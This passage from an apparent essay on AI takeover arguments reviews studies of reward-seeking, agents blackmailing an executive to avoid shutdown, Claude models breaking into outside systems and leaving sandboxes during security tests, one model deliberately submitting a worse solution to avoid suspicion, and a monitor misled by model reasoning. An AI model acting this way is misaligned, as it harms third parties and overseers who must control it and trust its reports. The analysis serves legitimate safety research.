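These results concern the first step in the argument, the flawed goal. They show that training for capability can produce a motive nobody intended, and that good behaviour during training is weak evidence of good motives. They don't show that the models are motivated to seek power. A model whose only goal is a high score on the present task has little reason to influence the distant future, and it might be easy to satisfy.

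Højmark and colleagues still see two dangers. When no grader is present, nothing keeps the model acting as its developers want. A very capable model might also try to take control of the process that rewards it. Nor can the researchers use their method to distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it, which is the situation Bostrom described as the treacherous turn.

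The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), a LessWrong blogger, tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in so many ways that this doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always turns models into reward-seekers.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

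The variety of tasks a model trains on may be part of the explanation. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

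More varied training can favor reward-seeking over habits that help with only one task. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 practice attempts. If these are split evenly across ten tasks, a habit that helps with only one task can be strengthened by 100 attempts, but if they are split across 500 tasks, it can be strengthened by only two. The habit of working out what the grader will reward may help with every task, so all 1,000 attempts can strengthen it in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also links varied training to reward-seeking. The less inclined a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before reward-seeking becomes dominant.

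If this is right, the training that makes a system broadly capable also pushes it towards a motive its developers didn't choose. Intelligence and goals would then be correlated in practice, as Chalmers suggests they may be, but in an unwelcome way.

However, the same reasoning applies to every habit that carries over between tasks. Checking one's work is useful almost everywhere, and so is honesty if graders reward it consistently. The toy model also assumes that thinking about reward earns higher scores than an AI system's other habits. That advantage could disappear where graders are hard to fool, or where doing the task well is the easiest way to score. Developers would therefore have to measure how strongly a given training run favors thinking about reward.

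### Agents that face replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI agents would harm people who stood in their way, by placing models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces some of the findings. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met an obstacle to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. The researchers attributed this to deliberate reasoning, not confusion. At the time, they knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

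Agents with ordinary business goals resisted being switched off, sometimes using methods they must have seen presented as wrong during training. This is some of the most direct evidence for instrumental convergence in trained systems because, unlike the theorems about power, it doesn't depend on shuffling an agent's goals.

The blackmail experiment is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents faced shutdown even if they behaved, so they had little to lose by trying blackmail. The experiment shows that their inhibitions were too weak to stop them in that situation, but not how often such situations would arise. The researchers also point out that the agents were reacting to an imminent threat, and that one could imagine agents acting against people who might threaten them later. A takeover would usually be preventive in this way, and the agent would have to create its own opportunity.

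### Four break-ins during security tests

By 2026, AI agents had harmed third parties. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information as part of a hacking exercise. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

| Model | What it appeared to believe | What it did |
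|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica | Broke into unrelated organizations' systems and downloaded files |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company that had agreed to take part | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
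| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

The damage was small compared with the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that inspect new software in isolation. The site that hosted the package removed it within an hour. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But a great many of those transcripts came from runs in which the model may have had no internet access, which makes the result less reassuring.

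In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures in the set-up, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It found that they were reckless, because they kept working on the task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

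Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised this about 1 percent of the time. It once wrote that publishing such a package on the real internet would not be acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

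That remark weakens Thorstad's argument from his conversation with GPT-4o, which gave sensible moral reasons for refusing to spread tumours. Mythos 5 also knew what it ought not to do, but this didn't restrain it because it persuaded itself that the rule didn't apply. People do this too, and rules about actions can fail in this way whenever an agent has to judge for itself whether a rule applies.

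Some warnings did restrain the model. In replays of the incident, it never published the package by its original route when told plainly that the machine was on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop 90 percent of the time if given just before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if given three steps earlier. Reminders that lose their effect this quickly offer little protection when an agent takes thousands of steps, because an overseer would have to repeat them every few steps.

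Mythos 5 also looked for money, a phone number and an email account, because it needed them to publish the package. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But it sought them only for the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. That fits Sharadin's view that modest goals require only modest means. The early Opus 4.6 even tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the set-up prevented it.

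### How openly the models misbehaved

Anthropic found no attempt in these incidents to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. A model waiting for a chance to take over would be unlikely to attack strangers to win a hacking exercise, so the incidents look more like overzealous attempts to complete the task than the start of a treacherous turn.

The models weren't completely candid, however. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case of real concealment that Anthropic documented. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

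Self-deception can also defeat oversight. Anthropic ran one of its language-model-based monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This is an example of safeguards sharing a weakness, since what misled the agent also misled its monitor. Other monitors, which Anthropic built afterwards to block such behaviour as it happens, caught it reliably.

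Careless testing can't explain everything in these incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions in a separate test, where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, describes a public divided between those who see only careless testing and those who fear that developers are about to lose control of their models. The two views are compatible, because containment often fails through carelessness, and an agent's motives matter most once it has failed.

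### Newer models and the tests they recognise

Anthropic then built simulations that resembled the incidents. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Others, set in ordinary programming work, required it to probe or break out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. These are the shares of runs in which each model misbehaved:

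| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models still act harmfully in artificial scenarios like those *Agentic Misalignment* introduced, though the newer scenarios involve hacking rather than blackmail. The rates of misbehaviour are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke it.

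In the table, more capable models do not always behave worse. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable model in one of its comparisons, yet it did far less harm than Mythos 5. The company suspects that harmful behavior depends mainly on how much a model learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks. When it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit such flaws, that version carried out a simulated attack on the software site Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. This agrees with what Højmark and colleagues found in gpt-oss-120b. It also gives developers something they can fix. But Anthropic had missed the problem before releasing Mythos 5, and learned how serious it was from the incidents.

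The improvement seems to have continued. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

These results do not establish that the danger has fallen by more than nine tenths, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports that an early version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in one of the institute's own tests. If the same share held for the sandbox tests, only 4 percent of scenarios would show how the model acts when it suspects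 nothing. An overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1 percent would then be compatible with any rate from zero to about 78 percent in those scenarios. The upper figure is an extreme possibility, not an estimate.

Suspicion may make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. In every run of Anthropic's hacking simulations that involved severe harm, the model regarded its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. This suspicion seems to have made harm more likely, much as someone may do things in a video game that they would never do in the street. But a model that thinks somebody is judging its character has an incentive to behave better. Højmark and colleagues quote one that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Nobody can tell whether to correct the figures up or down without knowing which kind of suspicion affected them.

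*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely after further training. The model appeared to be protecting the goals its developers intended. But a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to protect its own goals by behaving well until training ended. An agent needs this ability to carry out a treacherous turn, but having it doesn't show that the agent plans one.

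### Whether failures become more coherent

The classic picture of catastrophe needs an agent that pursues the wrong goal consistently over a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail in that way or just behave erratically. They give models the same task many times and divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 10², or 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The higher this share is, the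 more the failures look like accidents rather than steady pursuit of the wrong target.

The study tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. In the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

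Hägele and colleagues predict from this that AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, the argument that misalignment leads to takeover is weaker. An agent that keeps losing track of its goal would struggle to carry out a plan with many steps, and after an accident, no AI would be trying to stop people from repairing the damage.

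One limitation of error-incoherence is that it measures variance as a share of total error, not the amount of variance. If a model's squared bias falls from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8, its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though its answers scatter much less than before. A model can therefore become "more incoherent" in this sense while getting better at long plans. Hägele and colleagues also find that combining several attempts or giving a model a larger reasoning budget makes its failures less incoherent, and a capable agent could do both for itself.

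Their tasks also have a known right answer, and none gives the model an aim of its own to pursue. In the Mythos 5 incident, by comparison, the model settled on publishing its package within the first 70 of about 1,900 actions. It persisted through many failed attempts to open an account and succeeded around action 1,400. Yet the result resembled an industrial accident, since nobody wanted it and it served no purpose outside the exercise. A system can evidently pursue a task coherently while badly misunderstanding the world it is acting in.

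### What each side would have predicted

People use misaligned AI systems every day, and no catastrophe has followed. This doesn't settle whether the universal reading of "necessarily" is true, because that reading concerns highly capable agents, and it isn't clear that any system yet fully meets Carlsmith's two conditions. Defenders of the default or threshold reading can say that AI systems haven't yet reached the dangerous range of capability.

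They can also say that they would expect a weak agent to behave well whatever its values, because its chance of taking control is too small to make an attempt worthwhile. Present systems may all be in this position, but that may not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built.

The absence of catastrophe so far should therefore change few minds. Suppose someone finds two views equally plausible. The chance of getting this far without an AI catastrophe was 98 percent under the first view and 99.9 percent under the second. Learning that there has been no catastrophe should lower this person's confidence in the first view from 50 to about 49.5 percent.

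The details of the record separate the two camps somewhat better. Yudkowsky and Soares expected training to produce strange drives that nobody asked for, and the o3 experiment looks like a mild case. Their view also fits the finding that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. It gave less reason to expect agents that misbehave so openly, try to give up their tasks, or behave so much better from one version to the next. They can answer that a more skilful deceiver would also behave better in tests. That is true, but it means almost no result from a recognisable test could count against their view.

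The doubters' other expectations held up well. Grace expected AI systems to have slightly wrong values and developers to keep correcting them. The fall from 39 to about 3 percent is consistent with such correction, if the figures can be trusted. Thorstad expected models to learn ordinary moral limits from imperfect training, and the models in these incidents had learned them. Neither Grace nor Thorstad emphasised how easily a model may set those limits aside for the sake of something as trivial as an exercise.

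The most informative cases would be those in which a system has a real opportunity to do harm, doesn't think it is being tested, and holds back. One of the four incidents comes close. The internal research model recognised the name of a real company, said it was outside the exercise, and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. But in other replays, which began when the model's original target went offline and before it had attacked anyone else, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken down. The model then gave up within four steps every time.
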